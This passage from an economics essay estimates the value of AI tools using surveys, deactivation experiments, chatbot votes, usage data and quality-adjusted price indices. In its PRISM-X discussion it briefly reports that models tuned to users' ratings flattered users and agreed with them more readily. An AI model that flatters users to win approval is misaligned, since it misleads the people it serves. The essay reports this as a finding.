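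The gap between willingness to accept (WTA) and willingness to pay (WTP) persists when real money is involved. In a 2002 review, John Horowitz and Kenneth McConnell found that WTA was about seven times WTP on average, and that the ratio was no smaller in experiments with real payments. The ratio was lower for ordinary goods that people buy and sell. A 2014 review by Tuba Tunçel and James Hammitt found an average ratio of a little over three. The gap may be much larger for social media. In a small survey by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, which used hypothetical payments, the median respondent in one group would pay $1 for a month of Facebook, while the median respondent in another wanted $59 to give it up for a month.

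Income limits what people can pay but not what they can ask for, which explains part of the gap, though little of it for sums of $20 or $50. The gap can also be wide when a good has no close substitute, because other spending doesn't easily make up for its loss. The rest seems to come from loss aversion, the tendency to feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain.

In a 1990 experiment by Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler, students who had just received a coffee mug wanted a median of $7.12 to sell it, while students who could buy one offered $2.87. A third group, who had not been given a mug, chose between receiving one and receiving cash, and valued the mug at $3.12. Sellers and choosers would all leave with either a mug or money, but the choosers valued the mug at less than half as much because going without it didn't feel like a loss.

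The choosers' answers strengthen the case for using WTP to value a frontier freeze. People who miss out on future models are choosers, not sellers, so even if we ask how much money would compensate them, their answer should be near WTP. But a company that has planned its products around next year's model may well feel the freeze as a loss.

The choice between WTA and WTP makes a large difference. If WTA for AI tools is three times WTP, the $172 billion total would be about $57 billion measured by WTP. The choice should matter less when only one model disappears and others can do nearly the same work, because close substitutes narrow the gap between WTA and WTP. It also matters less the longer a restriction lasts, since a growing share of the population will never have used the restricted tools.

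### A month without Facebook

Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020), in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, paid Americans to deactivate Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 midterm election. They recruited 2,743 users through Facebook ads and used the BDM mechanism to find the smallest payment each would accept. The mean was $180 and the median $100. Multiplied by an estimated 172 million American users, the mean implies a surplus of about $31 billion for four weeks.

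Nearly everyone was randomly offered either $102 or nothing. The 61 percent of users who had asked for less than $102 were therefore split at random between those who left Facebook and those who stayed on as the control group. The researchers checked profile pages to see whether people kept to the deal, and more than 90 percent did.

Leaving Facebook freed about an hour a day, some of which people spent watching television alone and some with family and friends. They knew less about the news and held less polarized political views. Their well-being, measured by an index of survey questions, rose by 0.09 standard deviations, enough to move a person from the 50th percentile to about the 54th.

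So people demanded around $100 to give up Facebook and then felt slightly better without it. They may still have valued it correctly, since someone may want to follow the news or keep in touch with a cousin even if it doesn't make her happier. But time away from Facebook reduced the amount people wanted for staying off it another four weeks by up to 14 percent, and they continued to use it less after the experiment ended.

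If the later valuations are better informed, the $31 billion falls to about $27 billion, which is still very large. People may also ask for less after a month because they have found other ways to spend the time. In that case, their first answer was right for the first month but too high for later months. Either way, we can learn little from this result about the heaviest users, because anyone who asked for more than $102 stayed on Facebook.

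Self-control problems are a deeper objection to using these payments as a measure of welfare. Surplus counts whatever people choose as good for them, but many people use their phones more than they want to. Someone who wants to quit social media but can't may still demand $100 to do so. Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song later estimated that self-control problems account for 31 percent of social media use.

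With AI, dependence could inflate valuations in another way. A programmer who has let her skills lapse would demand more to give up AI than she would have two years earlier, and part of the increase would reflect her lost skills rather than better tools. She really would lose that much under a restriction lasting a few weeks, but the loss would shrink if the restriction lasted a few years, because she could relearn the skills.

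### When users would rather the product did not exist

People can also wish a product didn't exist even if they have no trouble with self-control. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2025) argues that some people use social media mainly because everyone around them does. The usual measure of surplus compares using the product with being the only one who doesn't, so it overstates the product's value if being left out is unpleasant.

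Let u(1, X) be the value to a person of using a product when a share X of other people use it, u(0, X) the value of not using it, and p the price. The researchers define two kinds of surplus for a user:

individual surplus = u(1, X) − p − u(0, X)

product market surplus = u(1, X) − p − u(0, 0)

The two lines differ only in the last term, which describes life without the product. In the first line everyone else still has it, and in the second nobody does. For example, suppose a student's welfare would be $0 if TikTok didn't exist. Now that most of her campus uses it, her welfare is −$80 if she stays off and −$25 if she joins. She joins, and would demand $55 to quit while everyone else stays, but she would pay $25 to have everyone quit.

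To measure both quantities, the researchers ran BDM experiments in 2023 with more than 1,000 students at American colleges. They asked how much each student would need to be paid to deactivate TikTok or Instagram for four weeks while everyone else stayed. Then they asked students to answer again, assuming that all other participants at their university had been offered money to leave too. Finally, they asked what each student would pay, or need to be paid, for all participants including themselves to deactivate. They promised to carry out the mass deactivation if they could recruit two-thirds of the students at a university, so that the last two questions were not purely hypothetical.

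Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026), in *Product market traps in social media*, report these averages for four weeks, with a minus sign where students would pay to be rid of the platform:

| | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Users, leaving alone | $55 | $47 |
| Users, when others have offers to leave too | $39 | $37 |
| Users, everyone leaves together | −$24 | −$6 |
| Users and nonusers, everyone leaves together | −$43 | −$9 |

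The fall from $55 to $39 is the ordinary network effect, since TikTok is less fun with fewer friends on it. What's new is the fall to −$24. Sixty percent of TikTok users and 46 percent of Instagram users would pay something for a campus-wide shutdown, as would 83 percent of TikTok nonusers and 56 percent of Instagram nonusers. When asked why they stayed, users who wanted a shutdown most often cited fear of missing out.

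How far the numbers generalize is uncertain. Only 57 percent of people who began the TikTok survey and 46 percent of those who began the Instagram survey agreed to take part in a deactivation study, and those who refused probably like the platforms more. Instagram participants put the chance of a mass deactivation at about 45 percent, so the stakes were only partly real to them. However, those who thought it more likely were even more in favor of a shutdown.

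The researchers also ran the experiment with map apps, which give nonusers little reason to feel left out. The product market surplus for maps was clearly positive, so the procedure doesn't automatically produce negative values. But this surplus was lower than the individual surplus, which suggests that part of the drop comes from something besides the fear of missing out, perhaps a dislike of other people's phone use.

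In their bids, 60 percent of the students who use TikTok were willing to pay for a four-week shutdown, but only 33 percent said they would prefer to live in a world without the app. Some may want everyone to take a month off without wanting TikTok to disappear for good. Scaling up the −$24 to value a permanent ban would therefore be a mistake.

Another reason a shared loss can be smaller than the sum of individual losses is that an alternative becomes more useful when all your friends have to move to it too. Bursztyn, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Markets for Network Goods*, found that people valued other social apps much more highly when a ban would remove everyone from TikTok than when they alone would leave.

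### Which uses of AI resemble social media

The closest evidence on AI comes from *Social Dynamics of AI Adoption* (Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues, 2025), which elicited real bids from about 2,000 parents of teenagers for a three-month premium AI subscription, worth $60, that their child would use for schoolwork. Each parent made four bids, one for each case in which 20, 40, 60 or 80 percent of other teenagers in their state used AI. The researchers then applied the bid for the percentage closest to the actual one. Parents who bid more than a randomly drawn sum got the subscription, and the others got that sum.

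The average bid rose by $1.83 for every ten-percentage-point increase in use by other teenagers. ECONtribute's *AI for homework* (2026) reports that bids rose by about $11, or more than 60 percent, as use went from 20 to 80 percent, which implies an increase from roughly $18 to $29. Some parents also read about a field experiment in which students who had practiced with unrestricted AI later scored nearly 20 percent lower on a test without it. These parents became much more pessimistic about AI's effect on their children's skills, but their bids hardly changed. They were more likely to support a ban, with 57 percent saying they would prefer a world where no students were allowed to use AI, compared with 44 percent of the other parents.

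If classmates' use of AI doesn't change how much AI helps a child who has it, and only makes things worse for a child who doesn't, then the extra $11 is what parents would pay to protect their child from other children's AI use. Under a restriction on all students, they wouldn't need that protection, so counting the $11 as a loss would overstate the cost. The study doesn't show that AI in schools has negative value overall, because it asked about a ban only in a survey question and didn't put a price on it. Fear of falling behind was also not the main reason parents gave. Chicago Booth's *Parents Worry About Their Kids Using AI* reports that 20 percent of those who supported a ban but allowed AI at home mentioned this fear, while more than 70 percent of parents said AI would help their children in the short run.

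Job applications probably work in a similar way. A polished AI-written cover letter helps an applicant while few others have one. Once everyone has one, nobody gains an advantage, and employers learn less from the letters. Any one applicant would still want a good deal of money to be the only one who stops using AI, even if most would prefer that everyone stop. Students graded on a curve face the same problem, and so do opposing parties in a lawsuit who use AI to produce ever longer filings.

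Most everyday uses of AI, such as asking a chatbot to explain a blood test or fix a spreadsheet, don't leave non-users worse off. When a firm uses AI to cut its costs, it takes customers from its rivals and may push them to adopt AI too, but customers gain from lower prices. The AI surveys don't separate competitive uses from the rest, so nobody can say how much of the $172 billion in value people would be content to give up if everyone else did too.

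The product market surplus is the right measure only when a restriction applies to everyone who competes. Students whose school bans AI lose their full individual surplus if they compete with students from schools that still allow it. The same is true of American firms if the United States restricts a model that their foreign competitors can still use.

### Real bids for AI

Some recent experiments have used the BDM mechanism to value AI more directly, though each answers a narrow question. Allu and Kagan (2026), in *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?*, had residents of New York and New Jersey search several thousand live events in New York City for one they would like to attend. Participants used menus and filters, an AI chat, or both. They then bid for the event they chose, with a chance of receiving real tickets. The bids measure how good a match people found, and the difference in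 bids between groups measures what the AI contributed.

People who had both the chat and the filters valued their chosen event about 22 percent more than people who had only the chat. They didn't value it significantly more than people who had only the filters, so adding AI to an ordinary search page brought no measurable benefit. People with only the chat often searched for events that weren't in the catalog and tended to pick one of the first suggestions. Newer models did no better than an old, cheap one. For this task, users would have lost little or nothing if the newest models had been withdrawn. But every model had to choose from the same listings, which limited how much a better model could help.

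Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, asked people to value whole models. In September 2025, 530 people from 52 countries talked to four models without knowing which was which, and stated the most they would pay for a weekly subscription to each, up to $10. *PRISM-X* used the BDM procedure but describes the bids as hypothetical. People valued a model adjusted to their own earlier ratings at $0.43 a week (about $22 a year) more than the unadjusted version, and a model adjusted to many people's pooled ratings at $0.33 a week more.

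The $0.43 is an incremental value, but the improvement came from further training of one small model. The problem of regret also applies. The adjusted models flattered users more and agreed with them more readily, and people rated conversations with those traits higher. Some of the $0.43 may be for flattery that users would be better off without.

In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026), participants bid real money from a fixed sum for the chance to use an AI tool on a task that paid $0.50 for success. Someone who bids $0.25 must think she has at least an even chance of succeeding with the tool. These bids show how far people trust AI on a given task, but the $0.50 reward limits them, and they don't measure any other reason to want AI.

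No published experiment appears to have paid people to go without AI chatbots and checked that they did. One reason may be that such an agreement is hard to enforce. The Facebook researchers could check a profile page to see whether an account was active, but someone who has promised to avoid AI can open any of a dozen chatbots, and search engines show AI answers even to people who don't ask for them.

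A company that runs a chatbot could easily enforce a narrower version by paying randomly chosen users to let it lock their accounts for a month. Those users could still switch to a competitor, so the payments they demanded would measure the product's incremental value rather than the total value of AI.

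## What choices between products reveal about the value of newer models

Economists can estimate a product's value from how customers respond to price changes and new products, which are much more common than experiments that cut off access. They have used sales records to value new goods ranging from breakfast cereals to minivans. Sales records for AI are more limited because most people use chatbots for free. But votes comparing anonymous chatbots come close to measuring what would be lost by freezing frontier AI for a year, and usage data from software developers show which models people stop using when a new one arrives.

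### Surplus from a demand curve

Suppose 10 million people pay $20 a month for an AI service, and each 1 percent rise in the price would drive away 2 percent of them. Economists call this a price elasticity of 2. If demand keeps falling along a straight line, a million subscribers leave for each extra dollar, and the last one leaves at $30, the reservation price. A subscriber willing to pay $29 gains $9 a month by paying $20, and one willing to pay $21 gains $1. Together these gains form a triangle between the demand curve and the price, $10 high and 10 million subscribers wide, with an area of $50 million a month.

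For any straight-line demand curve, the same triangle gives

consumer surplus = ½ × spending ÷ elasticity

Half of the $200 million in monthly spending, divided by the elasticity of 2, gives a surplus of $50 million a month. A low elasticity means a large surplus, because customers who keep buying when the price rises must value the product well above its price.

But the elasticity describes demand near $20, and the surplus depends on demand at much higher prices. If the elasticity stayed at 2 at every price, 4.4 million people would still pay $30, 400,000 would pay $100, and demand would never reach zero. The surplus on this curve is spending divided by one less than the elasticity, or $200 million a month, four times the first estimate. At $21 the two curves differ by less than 1 percent, so the company could hardly use its sales records to tell which is right. Economists who tried both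 approaches on supermarket data for frozen juice found that the gains from new products were about five times larger with the curve that never reaches zero.

In *Valuation of New Goods under Perfect and Imperfect Competition*, Hausman applied the method to Apple Cinnamon Cheerios, a cereal that General Mills launched in 1989. He estimated demand from supermarket sales and allowed some cereals to be closer substitutes than others, since Apple Cinnamon Cheerios are more like other Cheerios than like Shredded Wheat. His estimates put the reservation price at about twice the actual price and the surplus at about $78 million a year.

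The gain falls to 85 percent of that figure once the estimate allows for imperfect competition. General Mills owned other cereals that competed with the new one, and it could raise their prices because some of the customers who stopped buying them would switch to the new cereal.

Other economists doubted that one more flavor of Cheerios was worth $78 million a year. Hausman had used cereal prices in other cities to isolate price changes caused by costs. Timothy Bresnahan objected that a national advertising campaign would raise demand and prices in every city, which would distort the estimated elasticity. Shoppers also almost certainly never saw the cereal at twice its usual price, so the upper part of the demand curve rests on assumption. Hausman later responded by treating the value from a straight-line demand curve as a lower limit, because demand usually falls more slowly as prices get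 higher. He used much the same method to value telecommunications services that regulators had delayed.

A free chatbot defeats the simple formula altogether. Spending is zero, so the formula gives a surplus of zero whatever the elasticity.

### When people choose from a list

Economists can also model how people choose one product from a list, which they call discrete choice. In the standard version, a person's utility from product j is

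u_j = v_j − α·p_j + ε_j

Here v_j is the product's average appeal, p_j is its price, and α is the marginal utility of money, the amount of utility a person loses with each dollar spent. The last term, ε_j, is a random match between this person and this product, and the model draws it separately for every product. Each person picks the product with the highest total. If the random terms follow a particular bell-like distribution, the average surplus per person is, up to a constant,

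consumer surplus = (1/α) × ln Σ_j e^(v_j − α·p_j)

The formula adds up the exponentiated utilities of all the options on the list, takes the logarithm, and divides by α to convert utility into dollars.

Suppose α is 0.05, so that one util is worth $20, and the market has one chatbot, with a utility of 1 net of price. The log of e¹ is 1, which gives a surplus of $20. If a second company then launches an exact copy at the same price, the sum inside the log doubles, the log rises by 0.69, and the surplus rises by about $14, even though nobody can do anything new.

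The gain comes from the random terms, because a person with two products gets two draws and keeps the better one. This makes sense when products differ in ways the researcher hasn't measured, such as a chatbot's tone, but the formula adds the same gain for an exact duplicate. Any added product increases the sum because an exponential is always positive. The standard model therefore can't produce a loss from a new product, even one that most of its users would pay to have switched off for everyone.

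Amil Petrin's 2002 study of the minivan, which Chrysler introduced in 1984, gives an idea of how much this matters. Petrin estimated the average gain to people who bought one that year. A basic model of this kind put it at $7,414. The estimate fell to $3,171 when he let people's tastes for a car's features vary, and to $1,247 when he also added data on which kinds of households had bought minivans. In the first two versions, the random terms supplied more than the whole gain, so going by measured features alone, minivans made their buyers worse off. With the household data, the random terms supplied about a third of the gain, and what minivans offered those buyers explained most of it.

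Free products create a separate difficulty because researchers estimate α from how people trade quality against price, and nobody makes that trade when every option is free. Researchers can still infer from people's choices how much better one option is than another in utils, but they can't tell whether a util is worth $2 or $200.

### Votes between anonymous chatbots

On the website LMArena, a user types a request and two hidden AI models answer it. The user votes for one of the answers, for a tie, or for "both bad", and learns which models they were only after voting, so brand and habit can't affect the vote. *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs* (Caoui, 2025) uses about 129,000 English-language contests from the summer of 2024 and from April to July 2025 to estimate what users value in an answer.

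In this model, the utility of an answer depends on its length, formatting, readability and tone, and on the capabilities of the AI model that produced it, mainly its scores on standard tests. The weights vary by user and by request. People asking for code prefer models with high coding scores, while people who want help with writing slightly prefer models with lower coding scores. Overall, a model that scores ten points higher than its rival on a 100-point index of test scores wins about 58 percent of decided votes, all else equal.

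Caoui then applied the log-sum formula to the 11 main models available in July 2024 and the 22 available in July 2025, after reweighting the requests to match what people ask ChatGPT. Surplus per user rose by 38 percent if people pick the best model for every request, and by 54 percent if they use one company's models for everything. Capabilities account for 61 percent of the 38 percent gain, and better style and formatting for the rest. In coding, capabilities account for 71 percent of the gain.

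Caoui's comparison measures how much better off the same users are with the newer list of models, while the surveys cover the loss of all AI. For someone who already used AI, the gain Caoui measures is close to what they would have missed by July 2025 under a freeze beginning in July 2024. The comparison leaves out new users, many of whom would have started using AI even without the newer models.

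Still, part of the gain comes from the length of the list. The number of models doubled, and doubling a list adds ln 2, or 0.69 utils, even if every addition is a copy. In Caoui's results, surplus under the first assumption rises from 4.60 to 6.35 utils, a gain of 1.75. Capabilities are credited with 1.06 of that, but this figure includes the arrival of extra models. Taking out the effect of numbers leaves the following split, which uses Caoui's exchange rate of $98 for 4.60 utils:

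| Source of the gain | Utils | Per user per month |
|---|---|---|
| Twice as many models | 0.69 | $14.80 |
| More capable models | 0.37 | $7.80 |
| Better style and formatting | 0.69 | $14.70 |
| Total | 1.75 | $37.30 |

Some of the value in the first row is real. After releasing GPT-5, OpenAI brought back the older GPT-4o because many users missed its style, so variety is worth something. But the list for 2025 counts Claude Opus 4 with and without extended reasoning as two products, and the formula assumes that users know in advance which model will answer each request best. LMArena voters can pick the better answer because they have read both, whereas people usually choose a chatbot before seeing any answers.

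The second row may be too low because Caoui counts length as style, even though longer answers are often more complete. The average answer grew from 563 to 995 tokens (the chunks of text that models process).

How much of this a freeze would stop depends on its terms. If developers could keep adjusting the tone and formatting of existing models, users would still get much of the benefit in the third row. They might also get some of the benefit in the first row, since a company can release several versions of one model.

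### Where the dollars come from

LMArena is free, so its votes can't be used to convert utility into dollars. Caoui reports gains of $37.40 and $52.90 per user per month, which are 38 and 54 percent of $98. That $98 is the mean monthly valuation from the survey behind Collis and Brynjolfsson's $97 billion estimate, which Marginal Revolution quoted. If the survey overstates what people would really accept, Caoui's figures are too high as well, so they can't serve as an independent check on the surveys.

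The date given to the $98 figure is also wrong for this purpose. Caoui assigns it to July 2024, the start of the comparison, while Brynjolfsson and colleagues date it to July 2025, the end. If the later date is right, the 2024 value must have been lower, at about $71 under the first assumption and $64 under the second. The gains would then shrink to about $27 and $34. Collis describes a survey at the end of 2024, which would put the true figures between those implied by the two dates.

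Even the percentages depend on where zero is set. The gain is 1.75 utils under one assumption and 1.83 under the other, but that is 38 percent in the first case and 54 percent in the second, mostly because the starting levels are 4.60 and 3.38 utils. Caoui sets zero at the point where users start voting "both bad", and suggests that this threshold may reflect what people expect from a search engine. That would make it a reasonable stand-in for life without AI, but there is no way to confirm this from the votes. The 38 percent gain would be 67 percent, or $66 a month, if going without AI were really worth 2 utils on this scale, and 27 percent, or $26 a month, if it were worth minus 2.

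The votes alone establish the gain in utils, which is 1.75. This is equivalent to every model from 2024 improving enough to win 85 percent of decided votes against its earlier version. That is a big improvement for one year, but Caoui thinks that LMArena's technically minded users notice differences in quality more than most people do, and that the estimated gains are therefore upper limits for the general public.

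Caoui's dollar figures imply that the roughly 100 million existing American users would together be losing $45 billion to $63 billion a year by the end of a one-year freeze. If only the more capable models counted, at $7.80 a month per user, the loss would be about $9 billion a year. Both calculations use the same votes, so the sevenfold range comes from how the estimates treat variety, style and loyalty to one company.

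### What people give up when a new model arrives

In Caoui's market anyone can switch to any model at no cost. Usage records show what people do when they have to pay and switching takes some effort. The best public records come from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can use hundreds of models through one connection and pay by the token.

Fradkin (2025) found in *Demand for LLMs* that when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet dropped immediately, while use of GPT-4o and DeepSeek hardly changed. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) extended this work in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* and report that the older model lost nearly as much use as the newer one gained. Users later moved from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude 4 Sonnet in the same way, although many stayed with 3.7.

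They also had data from Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. After OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, the share of Azure's customers using each of the two most popular models fell steeply. Both were probably older OpenAI models, since few other models had many users on Azure at the time.

Other releases seem to have brought in new use. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, a fast and cheap model, soon overtook all the models that Fradkin compared it with, without any visible drop in their use. Similarly, xAI's coding model Grok Code Fast 1 won a large share of use on OpenRouter within a week in August 2025, while Claude 4 Sonnet continued on its earlier trend.

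Some of the "new use" on OpenRouter may have moved there from elsewhere. A developer who used to buy directly from Google and switches to OpenRouter looks like growth. So does a large app that joins in the same week as a release. OpenRouter's traffic also grew about fivefold between January and April 2025, which could hide a gradual loss of users by older models. The sudden drop in use of Claude 3.5 is easier to interpret, because few other events would make people leave a model on the day its successor appears.

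These patterns matter because they suggest where users would go if a model were withdrawn. If a new model mostly replaced its predecessor, most users would return to the predecessor and lose only the difference in value between the two. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4 Sonnet cost almost the same, so people who switched must have found the newer one at least slightly better, but their switching doesn't show how much better. Those who stayed with 3.7 would have lost nothing if Anthropic had withdrawn Claude 4.

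If a model brought in new use, withdrawing it could end that use altogether, but this may not be the greater loss, because people who start using a product only when it is free may value it at very little. Grok Code Fast 1, for example, was free in a popular coding app when it came out. Token counts don't measure how much people value a model, only how much text it processed.

In *Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market*, a student paper from New York University, Lisk (2026) used six months of OpenRouter data to estimate how price changes shift use between products. When the price of a proprietary product rises by 10 percent, use of another proprietary product rises by about 1.3 percent on average, and use of an open-source one by less than 0.1 percent. Likewise, when the price of an open-source product rises, use shifts mainly to other open-source products. Someone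 who lost a proprietary model would therefore most likely move to another proprietary model. The contrast is fairly stable when Lisk assumes a somewhat smaller market than in his main estimate, but his statistical model breaks down when he assumes a much larger one. He also had to group AI models by company and tier, because the price of an individual model almost never changes.

Since prices are this stable, rivals probably wouldn't raise theirs during a withdrawal of a few weeks, so users would lose the product but wouldn't also pay more for its substitutes.

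The price responses in these studies are too uncertain to estimate surplus from. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of about 1.1, but it measures how developers choose between companies that host the same open-source model, and is weak evidence of how much they need the model itself. Using it anyway would give a surplus of 45 percent of spending under the straight-line formula and about nine times spending under the constant-elasticity curve. Lisk finds an elasticity of 0.78 for his grouped products, and the constant-elasticity curve gives an infinite surplus at any value of 1 or less.

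### The loss from withdrawing one model

In the standard choice model, removing a product with a share s of all choices lowers users' average surplus by −ln(1 − s) utils. For a model with a 5 percent share, that is 0.051 utils, or about $1.10 per user per month at Caoui's exchange rate. With 115 million American users, a nineteen-day withdrawal would cost about $80 million. The 5 percent share is only illustrative, because Fable 5's actual share is not public. The resulting loss is less than a hundredth of the $9 billion estimated from the surveys for losing every chatbot over the same period.

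The formula assumes that people who lose the model switch to the other models in proportion to each one's popularity. The Claude releases suggest that most would go back to the previous Claude. If that model is nearly as good, the formula overstates the loss because it treats the withdrawn model as distinct. For users whose work fails on the older model, the formula understates the loss because it averages them with everyone else.

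Most developers don't use the most capable models for most of their work. Demirer and colleagues found that in December 2025, 90 percent of OpenRouter's tokens went to models that scored about 0.6 or less on an index where the best model scored above 0.7. Programmers used models closer to the top, while translators used much weaker ones. Withdrawing the best model would therefore directly affect a minority of uses, notably in programming.

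A freeze is different because it would also block new models in the middle of the market. The ten models that accounted for about 60 percent of use on OpenRouter in December 2025 did not exist in February of that year. A freeze in February would have kept all ten off the market, including the cheap ones that people use for routine work.

Switching may also be harder for firms than for chatbot users. On Azure, more than half of firms used only one model in a given month. Most of those that used several still did over 90 percent of their use on one, which Demirer and colleagues interpret as trying out alternatives rather than relying on them. A firm that has tested its prompts and software on one model has to repeat that work when the model is no longer available. None of the estimates from LMArena or OpenRouter include this extra work.

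The June order is a more direct test than any release because it removed a model from everyone at one known time and restored it at another. But Fable was so new that few firms had time to build anything around it. Even if usage records showed that customers went back to Opus smoothly, that would be little evidence of what happens when a model is withdrawn after customers have relied on it for a year.

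## What price indices adjusted for quality can show

AI developers rarely change a model's price after launch, but buyers get more for their money over time because developers keep releasing better models at similar prices. A quality-adjusted price index measures this by tracking the cost of a fixed level of quality. Analysts can use it to put a dollar value on part of AI's progress without asking people what AI is worth to them.

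### Matched models and hedonic regression

*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) uses three imaginary models to show why an ordinary price index misses most of this progress. The table gives a version with round numbers.

| | Year 0 | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of model A (capability 1) | $10.00 | $9.80 | $9.60 |
| Price of model B (capability 2) | – | $9.80 | $9.60 |
| Price of model C (capability 4) | – | – | $9.60 |
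| Matched-model index | 100 | 98 | 96 |
| Lowest price per unit of capability | $10.00 | $4.90 | $2.40 |

A matched-model index compares each model's price with the same model's earlier price. Model B has no earlier price when it goes on sale, so it enters the index only in year 2, and the index leaves out the improvement in capability from A to B. The index falls by 4 percent over the two years, while the lowest price of a unit of capability falls by 76 percent.

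If A's price had halved when B arrived, the matched-model index would have recorded the improvement. In official statistics on computer chips, the matched-model index understated how fast computing was getting cheaper once the list prices of older chips stopped falling. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics still uses matched models to price software.

The last row of the table assumes that buyers will pay twice as much for twice the capability. A hedonic price index drops that assumption and estimates from market prices how much more a better product costs. The researcher collects prices and quality measures for many products over many months and fits a regression, a line that relates price to quality as closely as possible. Zhu uses

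log p = α + β·θ + δ_t + error

Here p is a model's price in month t, θ is its capability, and α is a constant. The price gradient β is how much the log of the price rises with each extra unit of capability among models on sale in the same month. The month effect δ_t is how expensive models are in month t at any given capability. If δ falls, the same capability has become cheaper, and the index is this change in δ:

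change in δ = change in average log price − β × change in average capability

Suppose the average price stays the same for a year while average capability rises by one unit, and β is 0.5. Then δ falls by 0.5. Because prices are in logs, the same capability now costs e^−0.5, or 61 percent, of its old price, a fall of 39 percent.

### What market prices reveal about value

Sherwin Rosen showed in 1974 that a hedonic regression recovers the market's schedule of prices for different levels of quality. That schedule depends on sellers' costs and competition as well as on what buyers want, so it doesn't reveal anyone's preferences. Suppose a stronger model costs $10 more per million tokens than a weaker one. The regression gives $10 for the difference in quality, but a law firm that buys the stronger model values that difference at $10 or more, perhaps $500, and a shop that buys the weaker one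 values it at less than $10.

Ariel Pakes showed in 2003 that a hedonic index sets an upper limit on the change in the cost of living, which is the change in income that people need to stay as well off as before. Suppose a translator spent $1,000 on AI services last year and could buy the same services for $600 now. She might do even better by spending the $600 on something else, so she needs at most $600 to stay as well off, and her cost has fallen by at least 40 percent. This argument requires the goods in the index to resemble what she buys.

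### How fast AI prices have fallen

Zhu collected 21,024 list prices of text and code models, mostly from archived web pages, and built a capability scale from 4,605 scores on 64 benchmarks, the standard tests for AI models. The scale accounts for the difficulty of each benchmark, so it can include models tested on different benchmarks.

From January 2025 to July 2026, the matched-model index fell by 7 percent a year (0.07 in logs). The hedonic index fell by 40 percent a year (0.51 in logs), with a 95 percent interval of 10 to 59 percent (0.11 to 0.89). The average list price rose by 0.07 a year in logs, but rising capability lowered the hedonic index by 0.58, so better models account for its entire fall.

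The index fell in steps, when new models arrived. February and September 2025 account for half of the fall, and price changes on models already for sale contributed almost nothing in either month. From January to July 2026 the index rose by 0.05, with an interval from −0.19 to 0.28.

With so few steps, the result depends on which months are included. Starting in February 2025 lowers the yearly rate to 0.43, and adding August 2026 raises it to 0.73. Zhu's first version included August and reported the higher figure. But the August prices came from a different source than the other months' prices, and the median price change for the 203 models priced in both July and August was zero. Ending in July is therefore better, although Zhu chose this after seeing the August result.

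### Why the same ranking can give a different rate

Benchmark scores measure capability with error, and Zhu tried three ways of handling this error. The method chosen in advance gives the yearly fall of 0.51, but it probably understates the link between price and capability because it fills in uncertain capabilities without using prices. A standard statistical correction gives a fall of 0.75, and ignoring the error gives 0.89.

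The choice of benchmarks matters just as much. Ten of them serve as anchors, which connect older models to newer ones on the scale. On six of the nine anchors that Zhu could test, models from different years did better or worse than their overall capability predicted, possibly because developers had trained newer models on the test questions. Removing these six anchors hardly changes the ranking of models (correlation 0.998), but it reduces the yearly fall to between 0.34 and 0.38 under all three methods.

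The rate can change because a hedonic index depends on how far apart models are in capability, as well as how they rank. Suppose two models on sale in the same month cost $1 and $2, and the $2 model is more capable. Over the next year, the average model improves by one unit of capability at an unchanged average price. If the two models are one unit apart, each unit doubles the price, and the index falls by half. If they are two units apart, each unit raises the price by only 41 percent, and the index falls by 29 percent.

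Similarly, when Zhu ignored measurement error, dropping the suspect anchors cut the price gradient from 1.00 to 0.48 but barely changed the average gain in capability. Agreement about which models are best is therefore weak evidence of how fast quality-adjusted prices fall.

### Why estimates range from 40 percent to many-fold

Other studies report much faster falls, partly because they follow different models. Zhu's index covers all models on sale that have benchmark scores. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, has a similarly broad index. *Developments in Artificial Intelligence markets* (André, Bétin and colleagues, 2025) reports that this index fell by 80 percent in two years, and that cheaper and better models replaced 30 percent of those with the best combinations of price and performance each month. The OECD's 2026 update,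 *Artificial Intelligence markets*, reports a fall of nearly 80 percent for language models between January 2024 and April 2026, or about 50 percent a year.

OECD's *AIKoD data*, a note on the database behind the original index, describes a price adjustment for reasoning models, whose users pay for text they never see. The adjustment multiplies the output price by the visible share of the text. As written, this would make reasoning models look cheaper, although the hidden text makes them more expensive, so the note probably inverts the ratio.

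The research group Epoch AI instead tracks the price of the cheapest model that matches an older model's score. GPT-4 cost $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023. By December 2024, Microsoft's small model Phi 4 cost $0.12 and did better than GPT-4 on a set of PhD-level science questions. Epoch AI estimates that the price of GPT-4's level of performance on these questions fell 40-fold a year, and that the price of other levels fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year. Only buyers who needed exactly that performance and kept switching to the cheapest model would have saved this much. Each series also starts with the first model to reach a given score, and that model is usually expensive.

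In *Measuring the AI Economy*, Korinek and McKelvey (2026) track the price of the cheapest model in each of several capability tiers and combine these prices into one index. The index falls by about 97 percent a year when prices are measured per token, or 94 percent after adjusting for newer models' longer answers. Korinek and McKelvey caution that better benchmark scores may not bring equally large economic gains.

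Tracking the cheapest models can't explain the whole difference, because the lowest price among models above the January 2025 median for capability in Zhu's data fell by only 37 percent a year. Prices may have fallen faster in 2023 and 2024, before Zhu's main period. The sample also matters. For 56 models with usage records from 2025, Zhu's index falls sevenfold a year, and about 22-fold when heavily used models are given more weight.

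Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2026), in *Is Software Eating the World?*, get a result close to Zhu's by a different method. They argue that hedonic regression suits AI poorly because progress comes in jumps, so they divide the price of each new frontier model by its score on a capability index. The adjusted price falls by 38.5 percent a year, and the unadjusted price by 24.5 percent.

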